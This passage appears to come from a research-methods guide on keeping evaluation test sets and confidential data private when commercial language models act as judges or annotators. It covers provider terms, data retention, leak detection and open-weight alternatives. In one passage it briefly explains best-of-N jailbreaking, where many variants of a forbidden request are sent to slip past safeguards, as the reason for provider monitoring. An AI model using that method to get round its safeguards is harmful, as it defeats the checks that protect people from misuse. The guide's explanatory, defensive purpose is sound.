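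These allowances are tempting because they can cover a whole evaluation. In the earlier example, judging 10 systems on 500 items took 5,000 calls. At 2,000 tokens per call, counting both prompt and reply, the job uses 10 million tokens, a full day's allowance for the smaller models. The team would pay nothing for the judge, and OpenAI would be allowed to train on all 500 reference answers.

Organizations that share evaluation data can also get up to seven free evaluation runs a week. This data is likely to include the material that a benchmark's owners want to keep out of training. OpenAI says it will use shared data to measure model quality and inform future evaluation and training. It asks customers not to share anything confidential or proprietary, which seems to exclude a private test.

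Both kinds of sharing are off by default, and only an organization's owner can turn them on, for all projects or for selected ones. A researcher who uses a lab's shared key may not know what the owner chose. The researcher can partly check by grouping usage by service tier in the usage dashboard, which lists the free tokens under "data sharing incentive tier". Sharing may still be on if no free tokens appear, because some organizations are not eligible for them.

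Google may also train on data from some paid API use. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to 50% off the price of selected models, including Gemini 4 Argon, in return for permission to use the data under the terms for unpaid services. A European team should not assume that the regional exception still protects it after accepting the discount.

Google's logging feature creates a smaller risk. In July 2026, Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* still described logging as opt-in for project owners, but it is on by default for projects created on or after 26 October 2026. Google does not use these logs for product improvement unless the customer shares them, but it may train on shared datasets. A researcher who collects logged calls into a dataset, for instance to analyze a judging run, therefore has to watch for the option not to contribute it.

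### Paid APIs and institutional contracts

Ordinary paid use is much safer. OpenAI does not train on data sent to its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic agrees in its contract that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Google promises not to use prompts or responses from its paid services to improve its products. These promises remove much of the reason to avoid commercial evaluators, provided that nobody on the team has agreed to an exception.

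Anthropic has two exceptions that a team could trigger. Its *Service Specific Terms* allow training on data from customers who turn on Development Partner Mode. *About the Development Partner Program* describes the program as a voluntary way for organizations to share sessions from its coding assistant, Claude Code. The other exception is feedback. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, if a user of a commercial product clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and may train on it.

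A judge's tools can send the data elsewhere. If a judge uses Google Search to check facts, Google stores the prompts and outputs and may use them to debug and test the search feature, even for paying customers. If a judge running on OpenAI's API calls an outside tool server, that server's policies govern the data it receives. A team can avoid both problems by giving the judge no tools.

Company and university contracts for chat products usually offer similar protection. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anthropic does not train on data from Claude for Work. OpenAI's *Education terms* rule out using customers' content to develop or improve its services. A university may have negotiated its own contract, so researchers should ask for the signed version.

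The protection covers only the institutional account, not a researcher's personal one. Feedback remains a risk even in institutional accounts, although owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can disable the rating buttons for everyone with the "Rate chats" setting.

### Cloud resellers

Many teams use a commercial model through a cloud company that already has a contract with their university. Who receives the data then depends on who runs the model. Amazon hosts Claude models on Bedrock, and Google hosts them on Vertex AI. Anthropic states that it has no access to customers' inputs or outputs on these platforms, except for safety reviews of certain models. The team therefore also needs to check Amazon's or Google's terms.

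Requests made through Microsoft's Foundry service, by contrast, go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page about Claude Code. Two researchers could therefore both say they used Claude "through our cloud provider" when only one of them had sent the test to Anthropic. A team should ask which company's servers process the request and which company's terms apply. It needs to make a similar check when an outside company hosts an open-weight model.

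### Coding assistants in the test folder

A coding assistant can expose a test set without anyone deciding to send it. Suppose a researcher asks one to fix the scoring script. The assistant opens the test file to check its format, and the contents, including the answers, go to the provider in the next request. This can happen even if the team runs its judge on its own machines.

The researcher's login again determines whether the provider may train on the material. Anthropic trains on Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts when the training setting is on, but not on commercial customers' sessions unless they agree. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI* describes a similar policy for the company's command-line assistant. Google may train on prompts and code from people who sign in with a personal account or use an unpaid key, but not from people who use paid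 keys or cloud accounts.

Researchers who use OpenAI's Codex should check two settings. OpenAI may train on individual users' Codex tasks unless they opt out. A separate setting in Codex controls training on "full environments", and turning off training in ChatGPT does not change it.

Claude Code also has two feedback functions. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and the company may use it to improve its products. A separate satisfaction survey records only a rating, but may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session. If the user agrees, Anthropic receives the file contents unaltered, but its policy is not to train on them.

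The web version of Claude Code copies the whole repository, including any test files, to a machine that Anthropic manages, so those files leave the team's control even if the assistant never opens them. The test set is safest stored somewhere the assistant cannot reach, because the assistant may not follow a request to leave a file unopened.

### What a promise not to train covers

For paid use, OpenAI promises not to use customers' data to train or improve its models, and Google promises not to use it to improve its products. Anthropic's ban mentions only training. On its own, that ban might allow Anthropic to run several unreleased models on a customer's private test and pick the one that scored best, which would fit the product to the test without training on any item. Anthropic's contract largely rules this out by classing inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information,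 which the company may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract.

Data that a company derives from requests have less protection. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain the outputs of automatic classifiers as well as prompts and responses. For paid use, Google applies its general privacy policy to token counts, safety-filter triggers and quality metrics. In the consumer Gemini app, users' settings do not stop Google from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services. Token counts and filter results would not let a later model reproduce a test, but anonymized text might, because it can still contain the questions and answers after names are removed.

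A team may also give its rubric less protection than the rest of a request by writing it into the field descriptions of an output schema, a template that lists the fields the model must fill in. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI classes the schemas developers send to its API as system data, separate from customer content. The team can avoid the problem by keeping the rubric in the prompt and using plain field names.

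Consumer services that let users opt out of training commonly make an exception for safety classifiers, which are models that detect harmful or forbidden use. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has opted out. In 2024, Anthropic's terms limited this exception to detecting policy violations and enforcing its policies. Its 2025 terms also allow training on flagged material to advance its safety research.

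This exception matters mainly for tests made of harmful requests or hate speech, because ordinary exam questions are unlikely to trigger a safety review. If a company trained a filter on those harmful items, its later products might refuse them more reliably than new requests of the same kind, and the test would make those products look safer than they are.

Anthropic's commercial terms ban it from training on customers' data, with no written exception for safety classifiers. However, Anthropic can designate some models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review customers' requests to them, even if it has promised zero data retention. That clause does not mention training, but it matters for confidential human data because switching to a newer model could break a condition that the team met with the old one.

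A contract is better evidence than a privacy setting, but it offers limited compensation. Outsiders have no reliable way to detect a breach. Even if a team proved a breach, Anthropic's commercial terms generally limit liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A team that spent $200 on judging could not expect to recover the cost of writing a new benchmark. The main protection is the provider's interest in keeping its business customers, who have much more to lose from a broken promise than a research team does.

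### How the terms have changed

Since 2023, providers have generally given paying API customers more protection. OpenAI's promise dates from 1 March 2023 and does not cover requests that researchers sent to its API before then. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* of 20 March 2024 let the company use any content that customers submitted to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, but the version of 2 May 2024 limited this use to unpaid services.

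Consumer terms and feedback rules, however, have sometimes become less protective of user data, as Anthropic's did in 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic still promised not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code and kept the transcripts for only 30 days. Its current page no longer includes that promise and allows five years of storage.

Terms can also change during a single project. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 superseded versions from May 2023 to October 2025, or about one every two months. Anthropic's changes to its commercial terms normally take effect 30 days after it posts them and do not apply retroactively. A team should save a dated copy of the terms and a screenshot of its sharing settings before each round of judging. The methods section should also state whether the account was unpaid, discounted or fully paid, because readers cannot tell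 this from "we used the API" alone.

### Limits on reusing the labels

Providers also restrict what customers can do with an evaluator's output. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its services to train competing AI models or helping anyone else do so. Google bans using the Gemini API to develop models that compete with it. OpenAI's current services agreement bars customers from using output to develop competing models, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. These rules can apply even when the customer owns the output, as it does under Anthropic's terms.

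These clauses should not affect an analysis that only counts how many speeches an LLM annotator labeled "about trade", because counting trains no model. It is less clear whether they allow a team to train a small classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) expressly allowed customers to build models that classify or organize data, as long as they did not distribute the models or sell access to them. Under that wording, a political scientist could have trained a private topic classifier but could not have released it with the paper. A team that wants to release one now should check how the current agreement defines the exception.

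The risk is greater if the labels are used to train a model that does the same work as the provider's product. An open-weight judge trained on thousands of verdicts from a commercial judge could replace the commercial one, so the provider could reasonably call the new judge a competitor. Using the verdicts as rewards to train a new chatbot raises the same problem. Anthropic's consumer terms are broader, because their ban on competing products includes using the service "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

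Publishing the labels can breach the provider's terms even if nobody trains on them. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict some preview models on Google's cloud platform to evaluation and testing, and forbid customers to disclose the output to third parties. Before starting, a team that plans to release its labels with a paper should check that its model is on Google's list of exempt models.

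### Choosing a route

The table combines the providers' terms with the consequences of exposing each dataset. "Owners" are the people responsible for keeping the test secret. The rows for paid and institutional accounts assume that data sharing and feedback are off.

| Route | Public with labels | Public with hidden labels | Fully private | Confidential human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Acceptable, but report it | Questions only | No | No |
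| Unpaid or discounted API that allows training | Acceptable, but report it | Questions only | No | No |
| Paid API | Yes | Send labels only if the owners agree | Only if the owners accept a promise they cannot verify | Only if the data agreement and ethics approval allow it |
| Institutional contract | Yes | Send labels only if the owners agree | Same as paid API, after reading the signed contract | Only if the data agreement and ethics approval allow it |
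| Cloud reseller | Yes, if its terms exclude training | Same as paid API, after checking who runs the model | Same as paid API, after checking who runs the model | Only if the agreement and approval cover every company involved |
| Coding assistant | Follow the rule for the account | Keep labels out of its reach | Keep the test out of its reach | Keep the data out of its reach |

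## How long the provider keeps the data

A provider that promises not to train on test data may still store them, and the promise alone doesn't specify where or for how long. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that anyone who sends private data to a model should know where the provider stores them, how long it keeps them and what it does with them.

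Stored test items can reach people outside the research team in several ways, one of which is that the provider's staff may read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default its employees cannot read conversations kept under that policy, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems flag for potential harm.

A thief might also copy the provider's logs and post them online, where other companies' web crawlers could collect the questions and answers. The provider's promise not to train on the data would not bind those companies.

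The provider's terms may also change while it stores the data. In 2025, for example, Anthropic applied new terms to old chats that users resumed. Early deletion protects a team if the terms get worse, because a provider can apply new terms only to data it still has.

A 30-day retention limit gives less protection when a team reuses the same test often. If a team grades its 500 items with the provider's model every month, the provider will have a copy on its servers almost all the time.

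### A court order that suspended deletion

A court can stop a provider from deleting data on schedule. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that conversations OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Lawyers call such a duty a legal hold.

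According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests made under zero data retention. OpenAI had no log of those API requests to preserve. But a team that had judged a private test through an ordinary paid API account that spring could no longer count on OpenAI to delete the items after 30 days.

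A court order issued on 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, which dated from roughly April to September, and to keep preserving the logs of certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

A legal hold can expose the data to the other side's lawyers, though it gives the provider no new right to train on the data. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The conversations came from consumer accounts, not the API, but could still include pasted test items.

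### Logs, saved state and zero data retention

OpenAI stores API data for two purposes. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs to find customers who break its rules. It normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It also stores application state, which is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the customer wants to continue later. How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the feature.

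Customers can apply for one of two stricter settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs, except in rare cases involving images and files, and leaves every feature available. Zero data retention does the same and also overrides any request to save a response. Both need OpenAI's prior approval and have extra requirements, so a team should apply well before it starts judging.

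An organization's approval for zero data retention does not guarantee that every project in it has the setting, because an administrator can choose it for the whole organization and then switch it off for a single project. A researcher who uses a lab's shared key should check the setting for the project that the key belongs to.

OpenAI can keep some data for a while even under zero data retention. It may cache the model's intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours to avoid reprocessing the same opening text. Judging runs benefit from this caching because they repeat one rubric thousands of times. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

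### The batch-job trap

The setting's main weakness for annotators is that it covers only some endpoints, the addresses a program uses to reach different parts of the API. OpenAI publishes a table of retention rules for each endpoint, and the rows below matter most for judging and annotation.

| Task | Endpoint | Abuse logs | Application state | Can qualify for zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
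| Single text requests | `/v1/chat/completions` | 30 days | None by default | Yes |
| Single text requests, newer interface | `/v1/responses` | 30 days | At least 30 days by default | Yes |
| Batch jobs | `/v1/batches` | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Uploaded files | `/v1/files` | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | No |
| Hosted evaluations | `/v1/evals` | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
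| Fine-tuning jobs | `/v1/fine_tuning/jobs` | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Transcribing recordings | `/v1/audio/transcriptions` | None | None | Yes |

An annotator with 50,000 speeches to label has good reason to use a batch job, which costs less than single requests. The annotator uploads all the requests in one file, and OpenAI processes them when it has spare capacity. But OpenAI then stores the speeches, the codebook and the labels until someone deletes them. Turning on zero data retention does not help, because endpoints that don't qualify for it, including the batch endpoint, may still save application state.

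Hosted evaluations can be worse for a private test because the team gives OpenAI the questions, and often the reference answers, as an organized dataset, which OpenAI keeps on its servers until the team deletes it. If the team in the earlier example had used batch jobs and never deleted the data, all 60 copies of each reference answer could still be in storage years later.

The risk with batch jobs is that the provider stores the data, not that it trains on them. A team can avoid this by sending requests one at a time through an endpoint that qualifies for zero data retention, though this costs more. If it must use a batch job, the team can set an expiry date for its files when it uploads them and delete the results as soon as it has downloaded them.

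Without zero data retention, OpenAI's newer interface for single requests, `/v1/responses`, saves each response for at least 30 days unless the program sets the `store` option to false. This copy is separate from the abuse log, which OpenAI keeps regardless of the `store` setting.

The last row of the table is reassuring for interview research, since OpenAI stores neither the recording nor the transcript. But if the researcher then sends the transcript to an LLM annotator, the rules for text requests apply.

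### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models on the market, on 9 June 2026 without the option of zero data retention. Everyone using it had to let Anthropic store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule affected only organizations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored everyone else's data. It also applied on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the stored data stayed with the cloud company. Organizations that had zero data retention kept it for older Claude models.

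Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. One example it gave was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each attempt may look harmless, and a system that discards every request after checking it cannot detect the series. Anthropic's other examples were espionage and data extortion.

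The rule put ARC Prize in a difficult position, because the nonprofit requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and it keeps many of the puzzles secret. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair is turned into the second, then change a new grid in the same way.

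*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that ARC Prize had declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over its questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their prompts because of the rule. Others published scores, including Vals AI, which runs both public and proprietary tests.

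The dispute was briefly moot because a US export-control directive forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch (Constantin, 2026, *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5*). In July ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had not placed under the 30-day rule. The model scored 90.4% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (ARC Prize, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*). ARC Prize's objection in June had therefore been to the storage rule for one class of models, not to Anthropic in general.

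### Monitoring without giving the provider a copy

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company said "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider store sensitive content, but it did not name Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks show up only across several interactions, but its existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately. Under the new system, the customer's own cloud storage holds the prompts and responses, and automated systems look for patterns across them. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of problem and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share any content. OpenAI was also developing a version that would hold the data on OpenAI's servers,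 encrypted with keys that only the customer had.

Anthropic followed on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic and send any warnings straight to customers, whose staff can review them without involving Anthropic employees. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud companies for the storage.

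In the same announcement, Anthropic denied that it had introduced the 30-day rule to train on the data, stating that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This is consistent with the company's commercial terms, and the rule has a plausible purpose other than training. However, the two new systems weaken the case for the original rule, because they suggest that the monitoring needs stored data but that the provider need not store it.

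For the owner of a secret test, either system is better than storage by the provider, but the items still pass through the provider's servers, where the model and the safety systems process them. According to the trade publication The Stack, Anthropic's version still requires customers to keep data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. A university that adopts it will have a new copy of the test in its own cloud account and will need to protect that copy as carefully as the original.

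OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ordinary zero data retention from particular customers for particular models if it notifies them in writing first. It may then store their content in encrypted logs on its own servers, with no human review unless the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A team should therefore confirm its retention setting for the exact model it plans to use.

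### How ARC Prize came to test Fable

Until its new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for all three models:

| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | None listed |
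| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 97.5% | 90.0% | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

ARC Prize refused to test Fable 5 in June, so it must have done so some time after the model's release. The list does not give the terms on which it tested any of the three. ARC Prize's policy requires zero data retention from every provider, so Anthropic most likely granted it under the interim offer or a separate agreement.

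Other research teams cannot assume they will get the same treatment. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company still keeps data from all three Fable models for at least 30 days by default. The interim offer covers eligible customers' "own internal business applications" for a limited time, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. A team that wants to grade a benchmark should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that this counts as an internal business application.

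A team without zero data retention on Fable can still use zero data retention with an older Claude model, if Anthropic has approved it. Anthropic applies retention settings separately to each workspace, a division of a customer's account, so colleagues who need Fable can turn on storage in one workspace without affecting the workspace that holds the test.

### ARC Prize's policy as a model

ARC Prize assumes that contracts reduce leakage but don't rule it out, so it divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public puzzles. It sends the semi-private puzzles to commercial providers under zero-data-retention agreements, and admits that some may leak over time. It gives only a few trusted parties access to the private puzzles, which it uses to score its annual competition.

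ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes only the private ones as theoretically free from leakage. This division predates the dispute with Anthropic. *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) explains that the organization's leaderboard for commercial models used 100 semi-private puzzles so that nothing from the private set could leak.

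Several smaller rules reduce exposure further:

- ARC Prize does not let models search the web during a test, because a search query could carry part of a puzzle to another company.
- It rarely verifies outside entries that would send puzzles to an untrusted API.
- It tests only selected models, partly to limit how often the secret puzzles leave its hands.
- It tells providers not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they develop a model.

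ARC Prize also replaces its tests about once a year, so that the most important results come from puzzles that few companies have received. According to its *Blog*, it announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The first version dates from 2019, so the yearly schedule is recent. Replacing the tests is expensive because people have to write and try out every new puzzle.

### Reading the gap between public and secret scores

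To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares each model's scores on public and semi-private puzzles. Companies can train on the public puzzles, so a model may do better on those than on puzzles it has never seen. If the gap narrows over successive models, the semi-private puzzles may have started to leak. Suppose one model scores 80% on the public puzzles and 70% on the semi-private ones, and a later model scores 84% and 83%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, which is a reason to investigate.

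The warning sign of a leak depends on how hard the public and semi-private sets are relative to each other. In ARC-AGI-1 the public puzzles are easier, so a leak of the semi-private set would narrow the gap between the two scores, as in the example. In ARC-AGI-2 the sets are about equally hard, so a leak would push the semi-private score above the public one. In ARC-AGI-3 the public puzzles are harder and ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private set, so a leak would widen the gap. Anyone who copies this method needs to measure the normal gap before sending the secret items to a provider.

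Small gaps can also be due to chance. For a model that solves 90% of the puzzles in each of two sets of 120, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 120), or almost four points. When ARC Prize verifies outside entries on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points. An honest entrant could easily exceed that limit by chance, so a trend across many models is better evidence than one result.

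When models solve nearly every task, the gap between the two scores doesn't show whether anything has leaked, because the scores can hardly differ. Ten of the entries on ARC Prize's list, counting a family of related models as one, score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

The comparison can also miss a subtler problem. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colors ARC-AGI assigns to the numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor ARC-AGI. They concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, though they could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had helped.

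Training on the public puzzles alone could explain the model's knowledge. If the public and secret puzzles are very similar, training on the public ones will raise scores on both sets, and the gap between the scores may stay the same. A team that publishes sample questions for a private test should therefore make sure the samples do not teach models how to answer the private questions.

ARC Prize's precautions may be too weak for a test that needs an LLM judge. ARC Prize sends puzzles without their solutions, because a program can check a finished grid against the correct one. Fable 5.2 solved 93.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a log of its replies would still contain most of the correct answers, though it wouldn't show which ones were correct. A judging request for an essay question often includes the reference answer, clearly labeled. The owners of an essay test can keep a fully private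 set like ARC Prize's only if people grade the answers or the owners run the judge on their own machines.

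## Choosing and running an open-weight evaluator

Supporters of open-weight evaluators give four main reasons for running one locally. The data stay on the researchers' machines, the researchers can keep a snapshot (a fixed version of the model) for as long as they like, they can read the probabilities behind each answer, and no company can alter or withdraw the model. Only the first reason concerns leakage, while the rest concern whether anyone can repeat the work.

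### Arguments for open weights, and the replies

The political scientist Arthur Spirling made an early case for open weights in 2023. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) summarize it in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, he wanted tools that other researchers could inspect, and open-weight models let them save a version and use it again. In early 2024, Ollion, Shen and colleagues weighed the merits and limits of commercial models for social science in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*. In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) ask researchers who choose a commercial model to defend the choice, which is a weaker demand than a ban.

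*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that commercial models are unsuitable for most research that measures, compares or explains language models. It argues that scientists may not know which version of a commercial model answered, and that they cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of hidden components, such as output filters and system prompts (instructions that the provider adds to each request).

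This argument is weaker when the model is only a tool for labeling. A political scientist who labels 50,000 speeches mainly needs correct labels. If human coders have checked a sample and the team has saved every label, readers can redo the statistical analysis after the model is no longer available. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial models to the licensed software and online services that economists already use, often to produce outputs they can archive. But with only the saved labels, readers cannot apply the same annotator to new speeches or see how the results would change under a different codebook.

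A fixed version of an LLM judge is especially important for a leaderboard, because the owners keep adding systems. If the judge changes in March, the scores from February and April are not comparable until the owners regrade the February systems with the new judge.

Commercial providers usually agree by contract not to train on data sent through their paid interfaces. Grading locally therefore improves secrecy most for fully private tests and confidential data, where it also removes the risks of the provider storing the data.

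Commercial models may also be more accurate. However, *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared the best commercial model with the best open-weight model on 34 political science tasks and found that the commercial model's F1 was only 0.015 higher on average.

A third reply is that local computing favors rich research groups. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many academic groups cannot afford the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that open models typically need, and that installing the models takes skill. Michaelov and colleagues answer that convenience matters little if the resulting inferences are unreliable, but that does not help a group without the equipment. Hilbig's experience is a better answer, because he ran all five of his local models on one laptop with 32 GB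 of memory.

As a compromise, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) suggests that every study using a proprietary model also include at least one open model. Later researchers can then repeat the open model's results, but this does not keep the test data secret, because the commercial model still receives it.

### Commercial models that change under one name

The best-known early evidence that commercial models change comes from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on a test of recognizing prime numbers differed between versions by up to 60%. Nobody can repeat the whole comparison, because OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5.

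Sometimes the model a researcher is using changes because the name in their script is an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in 19 months. They also examined the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently stood for.

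Using an alias can also change what a study finds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

The evidence is mixed on whether requesting a dated snapshot keeps a model's behavior constant. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its average score was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend over the three months.

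The scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variation. Together, the cycles moved scores by 0.139 from lowest to highest, or about 14% of the scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the provider may use less computation when its servers are busy, but they could not observe this, and they tested only one problem. A team that grades one system on a Monday morning and its rival on a Saturday night could still mistake such a cycle for a difference in quality. Grading the two systems' answers in random order would remove that risk.

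*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same snapshot in a later experiment. In eight runs in May 2026, it found a clear evaluator effect, averaging 1.18 on the paper's measure. Eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but the analysis script could also have misread a small change in output format. The case is therefore weak evidence about the cause, though it does suggest that a pinned model name may not guarantee stable results.

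*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a subtler change between June and August in a model with a pinned name. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same. The model also used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs in June and in every run later. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers do not control the software that serves the model.

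A team that runs its evaluator locally controls that software. The evaluator can still change if someone updates a program or edits a prompt, but the team can find out what changed and undo it.

### Retirement and failed replications

A provider can also retire a snapshot. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon offered it for another 11 months. A team that loses a judge mid-project can therefore check whether a cloud company still runs it. This extends access only for a short time, and the cloud company's filters and settings may differ from the original provider's.

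*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the prompt, but notes that an older model may still be difficult to recover. Substituting its successor can change a study's conclusions. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three frontier models applied the same rubric to the same work tasks to measure each occupation's exposure to AI. The models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. One county-level estimate was significantly negative with one annotator and slightly positive, but not significant, with another.

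In the best-known study of repeated annotation, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same labeling tasks to language models and crowd workers over several months in 2024. By Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's account, the commercial models' results varied more from run to run than the crowd workers' did, enough to affect later statistical estimates. A locally installed Llama model's results varied less than the crowd workers'.

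Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the 2024 study tested several models but only one pool of crowd workers, and different pools might also have disagreed with each other. This objection weakens the claim that humans are more stable than language models in general, but it does not affect the local model's advantage over the commercial ones.

A saved model can give stable labels that are still wrong. If it is biased against one category, it will reproduce that bias every time. A permanent snapshot makes the bias easier to study but does not reduce it.

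### Reading the probabilities behind a verdict

Before a judge prints a score, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The printed score hides how close the decision was. Suppose a judge grades an essay from 1 to 5 and gives probabilities of 0.10 to a score of 3, 0.50 to a 4 and 0.40 to a 5. It will most likely print 4, but its expected score is

3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3

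For a second essay, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the expected score is 3.7. The two essays would probably get the same printed score, although their expected scores differ by 0.6. An annotation team can also use these probabilities to find texts on which the model was nearly undecided and send them to human coders.

Michaelov and colleagues note that some commercial APIs return probabilities for the text the model wrote, but they knew of no commercial model that gave researchers the full distribution or the probability of any token they chose. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because its written answer may not match the probabilities it calculated.

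The advantage is smaller for a judge that explains its reasoning first. The explanation often determines the score before the judge gives it, and one score may have a probability near 1. High probability also does not mean high accuracy, so the team needs human labels to learn how far to trust the probabilities.

### Choosing a model and its license

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often offer the best balance of performance and cost for annotation. They currently suggest Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. Maverick is far too large for a laptop, but Hilbig ran two Gemma 4 models, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and an earlier Mistral Small on one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises researchers in its subtitle to start small, start open, and validate.

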